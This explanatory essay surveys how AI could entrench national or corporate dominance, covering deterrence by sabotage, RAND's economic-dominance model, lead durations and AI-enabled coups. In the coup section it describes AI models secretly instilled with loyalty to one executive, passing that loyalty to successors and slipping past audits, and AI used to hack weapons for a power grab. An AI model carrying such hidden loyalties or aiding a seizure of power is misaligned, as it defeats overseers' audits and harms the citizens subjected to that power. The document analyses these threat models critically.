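In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that rival states would stop each other from using AI to achieve dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their reasoning has three steps:

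1. A state that built AI far beyond human ability might use it to overpower its rivals, or might lose control of it. Either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival.
2. The rivals would therefore spy on such a project and sabotage it before it succeeded. They could do so because large data centres are hard to hide and hard to protect.
3. Each state expects this, so none makes an all-out attempt at dominance.

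They think this situation already exists to some extent, and that governments should make it more stable. For example, states could say in advance what would provoke them, build data centres away from cities and let rivals verify what they are doing.

A state trying to hold back a rival's progress in AI would have serious trouble detecting dangerous projects. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to train a dangerous model. A breakthrough might also come from better software, without any new buildings. Nuclear inspectors knew what a plutonium plant looked like, but experts don't agree on which abilities would make an AI model capable of giving a state a decisive advantage. Spies could provide some of the missing information, since AI companies employ thousands of people, but a government might still act too late or attack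 a harmless project.

The threat of sabotage also has to be believable. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the leading state became dominant. Sabotage would halve the chance of that, but it carries a 5 per cent risk of a war in which the rival would lose 500, an expected loss of 25. If the rival thinks the leader has a 40 per cent chance of becoming dominant, sabotage reduces its expected loss from the leader's dominance by only 20, so it should hold back. At 80 per cent, the reduction is 40, so it should go ahead. The leader can therefore make considerable progress before the threat becomes believable, and has a strong incentive to make that progress look slower than it is.

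Nuclear deterrence is simpler because it threatens retaliation after an attack that nobody could miss, whereas the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang requires a state to strike first, based on a forecast. Sabotage may also only delay a rival, as Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor did at best, because the engineers would still know how to rebuild. The attacker might then have to strike again and again, risking war each time.

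Chip controls could make sabotage more likely, because a state that can't get enough chips may see it as the only way to avoid defeat, while one that expects to catch up has a reason to wait. The leading state could lower that risk by offering its rival a share of the benefits or a way to check what the leader is building, though either would reduce its lead.

An accident could also start a conflict. Data centres sometimes fail because of a fire or faulty software, and a government that expects sabotage might mistake one of these failures for an attack. The United States and China agreed in 2026 to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times. This could give them a chance to find out what had happened before they retaliated, though it would not stop either from attacking.

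## Could a temporary lead in AI become permanent?

A lead in AI can be measured in time, as how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, or in capability, as how much better the leader's models are today. The faster AI improves, the larger the lead in capability that comes from the same lead in time. If a follower is four months behind and capability doubles every four months, the leader's models are twice as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every month, they are 16 times as capable.

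These numbers illustrate compounding and do not forecast how fast AI will improve. Capability has no agreed unit, so "twice as capable" has to refer to something specific, such as finishing tasks that take a person twice as long. But the example shows how a delay of fixed length could become more dangerous for a follower.

### How AI research could widen a lead

Developers already use AI models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. Suppose this raises the leader's pace from one doubling every four months to one a month, and the follower speeds up by the same amount four months later. The leader's advantage grows from 2 times to 16 times, then stops growing. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to lengthen the follower's delay or use the gap to gain something the follower could not get back, such as control of most new chips.

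AI progress may not speed up, because research could get harder faster than AI improves it. Suppose the last doubling of AI capability took four months and the resulting model makes research twice as fast. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, the developer finishes it in three months. If it takes three times as much work, the developer needs six months. With diminishing returns that severe, progress slows, and a four-month delay puts the follower less far behind each time.

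Followers can also skip work the leader had to do, including the experiments that failed, by reading published research, training on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation) and hiring the leader's staff. A shortage of chips slows everyone's experiments, but it narrows the lead only if the leader does not own most of the chips.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research institute RAND, models how a head start in AI could turn into lasting economic dominance. A country or bloc has a decisive economic advantage if feedback in the economy widens its lead faster than copying and competition narrow it, so that no policy realistically available to the follower would restore the balance. Such an advantage need not enable the leader to conquer anyone, and Sytsma does not claim that it would last forever.

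The model has two blocs that make a single product. It assumes that AI can do any job a person can and reliably does what its operators want, and that the strength of each feedback never changes. It leaves out trade, alliances and political resistance.

Five gaps separate the leader from the follower: technology (x), or how good their AI is; deployment (z), or how much work it does in the economy; AI hardware (h); other capital per person, such as factories (k); and income per person (y). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means they are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Three of the gaps change over time as follows:

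dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

| Symbol | Meaning | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which fades after 3 to 24 months | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How fast a technology lead fades (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment lead fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
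| λh | How fast a hardware lead fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much deploying AI helps to improve it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much an income lead adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The term min(z, h) means that the leader learns only from AI it has the hardware to run. The income gap is y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z), where α, capital's share of income, is 0.3. If hardware is short, h replaces z.

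If the leader's technology becomes twice as good as the follower's and nothing else changes, the leader's income will be about 1.6 times the follower's (2 to the power 0.7). Better technology also makes factories and equipment more profitable, so investors build more of them until the leader's income is twice the follower's. Sytsma runs the model with this investment happening either immediately or gradually.

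### When the lead grows by itself

Once the head start has faded, the leader can still pull away in any of these ways:

1. **Self-improving AI.** If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster. Within the ranges above, this always makes the lead grow. Sytsma calls it an intelligence explosion.
2. **A development flywheel.** Technology spreads to the follower, but hardware is plentiful and βρ is greater than λxλz. The leader learns from deploying AI and deploys more as it improves, faster than the follower catches up.
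3. **Reinvestment in hardware.** Hardware is short, but βμ is greater than λx(λh + μ). The leader spends its extra income on chips, runs more AI and learns from it. (This version of the condition assumes that investors respond at once.)

A chip shortage protects the follower only until the leader invests enough to escape it. Suppose that leads in technology, deployment and hardware would each fade by about 14 per cent a year if left alone (λx, λz and λh are all −0.15), and that β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.4. With plentiful hardware, the lead grows because βρ (0.08) is greater than λxλz (0.0225). With scarce hardware and μ at 0.05, the lead shrinks because βμ is 0.01, below the 0.015 threshold for growth. If the leader doubles μ to 0.1, βμ rises to 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.0075, and the lead grows again.

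Sytsma illustrates the possibilities with four scenarios, each of which gives the leader a six-month head start.

| Scenario | λx | β | ρ | μ | Result over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | The follower catches up |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | The leader stays ahead without pulling away |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | The leader pulls far ahead |
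| Intelligence explosion | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | The leader pulls far ahead |

### What the simulations can and can't show

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges. The conditions for a growing lead held in about 80 per cent of them. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. A leader that rich could put a tenth of its income into hardware, which would be at least ten times the follower's entire income.

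With rapid investment, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of these 100-fold gaps from 46 to 62 per cent, but barely changed how often the lead grew at all. In a model like this, the feedbacks determine whether the leader pulls away, and the head start affects how quickly that happens.

The shares depend on the range of λx that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which meant that about five-eighths of the runs assumed self-improving AI from the start. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 cases in which the gap reached 100-fold. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs, or about 5 per cent, reached that gap. The term "decisive" also overstates some of the leads, since in the runs where the lead kept growing but stayed below 100-fold, the leader ended up only about 30 per cent richer on average.

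The upper limit of 0.50 for λx is based on Eth and Davidson's estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma assumes a fourfold speed-up, counts half of software progress as relevant, and assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up, which gives extra growth of about 0.5 a year. That amount is fixed, but the model multiplies λx by the size of the existing lead. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The model adds less growth than the estimate implies for smaller leads, and more for larger ones.

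The assumption that AI can do every job matters too. Sytsma shows that as long as people still do much of the work, extra AI adds less to output. This weakens any feedback loop that depends on deploying AI, though a lead could still grow.

Sytsma also tests what the follower could do once the leader is five times as rich. A policy of "full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and other supplies, while "ecosystem containment" limits the use of its AI in other countries. Without self-improving AI, the strongest version of denial prevented 93 per cent of the 100-fold gaps and the strongest containment prevented 19 per cent. With self-improving AI, denial prevented only 12 per cent and containment only 1 per cent.

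Denial fails against self-improving AI largely because Sytsma modelled its effect as small. Even the strongest version lowers λx by only 0.06, which makes little difference if λx is 0.3 or 0.4. Followers might also find denial hard to carry out in practice. China, for example, could withhold rare earths but not the best chips.

Sytsma concludes that intervening early matters more than intervening forcefully. The simulations support this better for self-improving AI than for the other cases. Without self-improvement, switching from weak to strong denial at the same moment raised the success rate from 30 to 93 per cent, and strong denial worked about as well if the follower started somewhat later.

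The model shows that a lead could reinforce itself without self-improving AI, even if technology spreads to the follower. Economists would need to measure the feedbacks to estimate how likely this is.

### How long have AI leads lasted?

Individual AI models have not kept the lead for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 more models took first place. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

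The leading company changed less often than the leading model. OpenAI led for more than six months, first with o1-mini for 96 days and then with o1 for another 98. Some changes in the lead may also be too small to mean anything. In the June data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

American developers keep overtaking one another, but their country's lead over China has lasted much longer than any one company's. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. The national lead is more relevant to RAND's model than the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic, because the model compares blocs.

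Open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the best closed models. Epoch AI found that they trailed by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if its score is not clearly worse than the closed model's, allowing for uncertainty. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

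The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their public scores, so the index may make them look closer to the leaders than they are.

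Unreleased models are a bigger problem. If a developer finishes a model in January, uses it for its own research and releases it in July, the index records no lead until July. A developer whose model greatly speeds up research has a strong reason to delay the release in this way, so the index could miss the kind of lead most likely to last. The follower may have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the published one.

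Even a perfect measure of capability would cover only one of the gaps in RAND's model. A short article about the model, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, points out that a follower can catch up in capability without catching up economically. For example, two countries might have equally good AI models while one has ten times as many chips to run them on.

Measures of how much AI speeds up AI research can also mislead. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of the time on a research project, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The coding then takes 4 per cent of the original time and everything else still takes 60 per cent, so the project is only about 1.6 times as fast. A developer could have AI write nearly all its code and still be waiting for chips or good ideas. The share of code that AI writes therefore shows how widely developers use AI, but not how much sooner they finish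 the next model.

### Would a leader without rivals stagnate?

A leader that escaped competition might not keep improving. Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that central control is good for improving a known technology but bad for discovering a new one. Nobody knows in advance which idea will work, so a country with many independent firms is more likely to try the right one.

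Frey's evidence comes mostly from the history of computing. The Soviet Union sent the first person into space but fell behind in computers. It developed them under central direction at Zelenograd, while independent firms experimented in Silicon Valley. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones. But about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving production processes, and Japan lost ground when innovation shifted to software. In the United States, antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T made it easier for new firms to compete.

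The benchmark results Frey used are out of date. He noted that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but scored only about 5 per cent on ARC, a set of reasoning puzzles, while a leaner method scored more than 20 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified that leading models score above 97 per cent on the original version. Developers achieved this partly by training models to work through problems step by step, rather than by scale alone. But large, established developers did much of that work, which counts against the claim that discovery depends on newcomers.

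The historical argument doesn't depend on the benchmark, but it has its own weaknesses. The Soviet computer industry also suffered from export controls and badly designed incentives, so concentration alone doesn't explain its failure. AT&T's monopoly produced the transistor, though independent firms did much to build the semiconductor industry. This suggests that a monopolist can make discoveries but may not find all the best uses for them.

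AIs that do research could weaken Frey's argument further. A single developer might assign 10,000 copies of a model to work on different ideas, which would give the developer some of the variety of a competitive industry. But the copies might share blind spots, and the same few managers would decide which ideas got computing power.

Frey also worries about non-compete clauses, which stop employees from taking what they know to a rival or a new firm. This may be less of a problem among the leading American AI developers, because most are based in California, which generally doesn't enforce such clauses.

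A leader that stagnated would lose its dominance only if someone else was free to overtake it. The Soviet Union fell behind because it could not stop the United States from building better computers. A company that dominated one country would still face foreign rivals, but a leader that controlled chips worldwide could stagnate for decades without being replaced.

### Signs that a lead is sustaining itself

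The clearest sign that a lead is becoming permanent would be a growing delay before followers match the leader's capabilities. If a follower is four months behind one year, seven the next and twelve the year after, it is taking longer than the leader to make the same progress. A growing gap in capability is weaker evidence, because the gap can also grow when progress speeds up and the delay stays the same.

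A lead that kept growing after its original cause had gone would also be worrying. Suppose a developer is ahead because of one new training method. If it publishes the method, or the inventors join a rival, its lead should shrink within a generation or two of models. If the lead grows instead, something else must be sustaining it. An observer would still have to rule out ordinary explanations, such as a rival running out of money.

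Sytsma recommends tracking the feedbacks, including how quickly the leader deploys AI, how much it reinvests in hardware and how much it learns from deployment. One developer's share of new AI chips might rise from 20 to 30 to 45 per cent over three years. This would be more worrying if the developer paid for the chips from its AI revenue than if investors paid for them, because rivals can find investors too but can't easily replace lost customers.

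Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could directly test whether a developer's lead in AI speeds up its own research enough to widen that lead. They could give two similar teams the same AI research problem and the same number of chips, but let one use the developer's newest model and the other only the best model available to rivals. If the first team finished in three months and the second in four, the developer would have a useful advantage. If the next generation of models cut the first team's time to one month while the second team still needed three, the developer's lead would probably be helping it pull further ahead.

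## Does AI free those in power from the people who could replace them?

A government or company can be far ahead of its rivals and still lose power to the people who work for it. AI could reduce that risk by letting those in charge need the cooperation of fewer soldiers, officials and workers. The best evidence so far comes from the Chinese police's use of facial recognition, which is only a small part of what worries people who write about AI and power.

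### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp head of the German government. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to pay him, and workers across the country went on strike. Kapp's soldiers could occupy the ministries, but he couldn't run them without more cooperation, and he gave up after four days.

Taxpayers and soldiers have had similar power. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for 11 years, then had to recall it in 1640 because he needed money for a war against the Scots. Nicholas II of Russia lost his throne in 1917 within days of a mutiny by soldiers he had ordered to fire on crowds. Rulers know this can happen, so people who could withhold taxes, labour or obedience often win concessions without doing so.

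### How AI could reduce that need

AI could make a government less dependent on workers for revenue. Suppose a government raises $120 billion a year, all from taxes on workers. The workers threaten a month-long strike unless they get a concession that would cost $6 billion. The strike would cost the government $10 billion in lost taxes, so it gives in. If automated companies later provide $100 billion of the $120 billion, the same strike would cost less than $2 billion, and the government can refuse.

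*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live off oil or minerals to become less accountable to their citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a change in how the government is funded.

Surveillance helps a ruler find opponents before there are many of them. A few police officers can arrest ten organisers, but stopping a crowd of 100,000 takes thousands of soldiers, any of whom may refuse to shoot.

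AI could also do the work of officials. Forethought points out that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff. A president with enough AI systems could examine every opponent's tax returns for offences that authorities overlook in everyone else, without needing tax inspectors who might object or tell a journalist.

Autonomous weapons would reduce the number of people needed to seize or hold power, and a smaller plot is easier to keep secret. If each officer in a plot has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of a coup staying secret is about 12 per cent if it needs 20 officers and 73 per cent if it needs three.

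These changes need not happen at the same time. Police can already buy surveillance software, but replacing most workers or soldiers would require AI and robots that can do nearly everything those people do.

### What facial recognition did for the Chinese police

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether AI and autocratic rule strengthen each other in China. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They identified 7,837 companies that made facial-recognition software and 28,023 contracts between such companies and police or other security agencies.

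Local police bought more of this software after unrest. When a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) had about 18 extra incidents, its police signed roughly 0.7 extra contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Places with more unrest may differ in other ways, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, local weather helped determine whether it broke out in a particular prefecture too. Weather has little other connection with how much a police department spends on software. Unrest that the weather helped to explain was also followed by more purchases, which is good evidence that unrest caused them.

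The software also seems to have curbed unrest. Weather that favoured unrest raised it by about a quarter less in prefectures whose police had bought one standard deviation more of the software (a measure of how widely the figures vary). The reduction was more than half where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Similar software in public banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. But the estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to about a half.

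Police departments that bought the software hired fewer people a year later, and more of those they hired worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is modest but direct evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs for political control.

The software companies benefited too. Within two years of its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more programs than it otherwise would have, a 49 per cent increase, and about five of them were for commercial customers. These contracts also roughly tripled the chance that a company began exporting, although the data include only 176 export deals. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that companies without contracts suffered.

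"AI-tocracy" concludes that government spending on repression funded innovation, which made further repression easier. It doesn't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that the country's AI industry depends mainly on repression. Because it covers only facial-recognition companies, it can't show whether the government contracts drew engineers away from other fields.

### Why the Chinese government welcomed what the tsar feared

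Nicholas I's ministers saw railways as a threat to his power. A railway carried anyone who bought a ticket, and the factories it served brought discontented workers together in cities. Chinese police, by contrast, controlled how they used facial recognition, and the government could supply the data that improved it. The government therefore gained more security and a growing industry. Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the political replacement effect leaves out technologies like this one, which make a ruler safer.

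Some kinds of AI may worry autocrats, as railways worried some earlier rulers. An autocrat might try to restrict a chatbot that explains the law or helps strangers organise, while buying more surveillance technology.

The Chinese study can't show what would happen if AI replaced the police altogether. Facial recognition can identify a protester, but officers still have to make the arrest. The study also measured unrest among the public, whereas dictators have more often fallen to insiders.

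### How exclusive access could lead to a coup

Forethought is concerned with future AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. The danger is greatest if only a few people have such AI, because if everyone had it, people could use it to check one another.

Access to the newest AI models could narrow if there are fewer leading developers. This could happen because training becomes too expensive, using AI for research speeds up the leader's progress, or a government merges the developers into one project. Access could also narrow inside each developer. Many employees now need the newest models for their work, but if AI takes over the research, a chief executive could restrict those models to a handful of people, perhaps citing security.

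Those people could use AI to hack an army's automated weapons, or to design weapons and have robots build them in secret. They could also use it for ordinary politics, such as finding loopholes in a constitution. They might not need to control the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

AI systems could also be loyal to one person. A head of state might openly insist that military robots obey him, and in a crisis the army might agree before anyone had decided how the robots should respond to illegal orders. Or a chief executive might secretly instruct the AI that builds the next model to make that model loyal to him. Each model could then pass this loyalty on to its successor, and the army could eventually buy one of these models.

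A secret loyalty would have to survive every inspection. If independent auditors have a 30 per cent chance of finding it in each generation of models, it has a 24 per cent chance of lasting through four. The auditors' chances would be much worse if the developer's AI were far better than theirs, or if all four audits missed it for the same reason.

Forethought calls the risk of such seizures of power "alarmingly high". Its scenarios are good reason to think they could happen, but we can't tell from them how likely that is. Each scenario requires several things to go wrong, and nobody has yet attempted anything like it.

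### Losing influence without a coup

Power could also become concentrated without anyone overthrowing a government. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two slower processes alongside the danger of coups. First, a company or country could become so rich that existing institutions could no longer restrain it. Second, most people could lose the ability to understand what was happening and act together. For example, they might come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favoured the companies that built them.

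*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that people could lose influence over society's main systems through ordinary incentives. No single breakthrough or hostile AI is necessary. Suppose each employer automates because its competitors have, and each ministry does so to save money. Each decision might be sensible on its own, yet after 20 years the economy and the government might no longer depend on citizens.

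These accounts disagree about who would end up in control. In Forethought's scenarios, an AI company executive or an official deliberately takes power. 80,000 Hours allows for this, but also for a company that outgrows the government without ever planning to rule. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, perhaps no person would be in control.

The difference affects what would help. Checking AI systems for secret loyalties could stop a coup but would do nothing about employers who no longer need workers. Closer government supervision of companies might prevent an executive from seizing power but, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, could make it easier for an official to do so.

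The slower accounts are harder to test because they don't predict a particular event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a financial crash or a public backlash could interrupt that progress and give people time to respond.

Experts also disagree widely about when AI could do all human work. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. When asked about automating all occupations, they gave the same chance by 2116. Changing the wording moved the date by 69 years, so neither date deserves much confidence.

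### Could such a regime last indefinitely?

Most regimes eventually end because the ruler dies, the people revolt, insiders turn on him or another country defeats him. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could remove three of these dangers. AI systems could keep pursuing a dictator's goals after his death. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did the work and the fighting, and a regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Forethought warns that a ruler could also guard against insiders by replacing even his closest allies with loyal AI systems.

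*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution run by AI systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. People forget or reinterpret what a founder wanted, but computers can store many exact copies of an AI system and use them to correct any that change.

This shows at most that such a regime is technically possible. An exact record of a ruler's goals would not settle how to apply them to situations he never imagined. The regime would also need to defeat or absorb every foreign rival first, which no state has come close to doing.

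80,000 Hours points out that a ruler who was certain of staying in power would have less reason to torture dissidents or censor the press. But if he enjoyed doing so, he would have no practical reason to stop. Even if he were kind, his subjects could do nothing about his mistakes.

### Who could still resist?

The people around a ruler have a strong reason to object to automation, because AI could replace them too. A general who helps to automate the army gives the ruler less reason to keep him. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks that even most powerful people have an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power. But the general has to recognise the danger while he still has soldiers. If the ruler automates one unit at a time, each step may seem too small to justify the risk of rebelling.

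Competition among AI developers should also help, since a government can't rely on one company's secretly loyal AI if another company's AI can check it. Competition helps less against a government that openly wants AI for repression. If five companies could supply the AI and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, there is still a 67 per cent chance that at least one will agree. A government may also be able to force a company to cooperate.

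The owners of AI systems will still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Technicians could shut down a data centre, and foreign suppliers could withhold parts. This dependence may last longer than the need for office workers, because ending it would require robots to do a great deal of varied physical work. But a ruler can more easily bribe or watch a few thousand technicians than millions of taxpayers.

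Citizens can also use AI to document abuses, understand proposed laws or organise. Open-weight models are particularly useful for this because nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. But the government will probably have better models and far more chips, and it may be able to make companies hand over citizens' chatbot conversations. AI is likely to help citizens most where courts, elections and a free press already let them act on what they learn.

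A ruler may also not trust AI. A dictator who can't tell whether his robots are loyal may prefer human soldiers, whose motives he understands. Better methods for making AI reliable would remove this obstacle, though they would also make AI safer in other ways.

### Sharing access and dividing control

Forethought recommends giving several independent groups access to powerful AI, but not the same access to everything. The drawbacks in the table are partly inferences.

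| What the AI can do | Who would get access or oversight | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Design weapons | Several government bodies would oversee its use | More people know dangerous secrets |
| Break into computers | First those who protect critical systems, then others | Someone might exploit a flaw instead of repairing it |
| Carry out AI research | The developer's employees and auditors | More chances to leak methods or weights |
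| Plan strategy | The public if safe, otherwise many groups, including all political parties | It could also help people who want to manipulate others |

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies, so that they could repair their software first, resembled the second row.

Wider access makes theft more likely. If each organisation that holds a dangerous model has a 2 per cent chance a year of letting it leak, the chance that at least one of ten will do so is about 18 per cent a year. The risk is smaller if the weights stay in one place and the organisations use the model through a monitored connection. But this arrangement protects against a seizure of power only if whoever holds the weights can't cut the others off alone.

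Forethought also wants to divide control over military AI. Large groups of autonomous weapons might need orders from several officers, and the army could buy from several suppliers. Those suppliers would have to use AI from different developers, or one hidden flaw could affect all their systems. Requiring more approvals would slow the army down in a war, which gives commanders a respectable reason to oppose that requirement.

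*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. This would make it harder for one government to control all advanced AI, but would create more sites to guard.

A single government project might protect its models better and would not have to race domestic competitors. But it would leave the army with one supplier and nobody qualified to check its work. Forethought therefore advises against centralising AI development unless other dangers make it necessary, and wants the legislature, the courts and ideally allied countries to oversee any such project.

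A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, though Forethought expects some to be harder to remove than others. For example, a government can't rewrite an AI company's terms of service by itself, but it could threaten the company. Leaders also have more reason to accept limits now, while none of them knows who could seize power.
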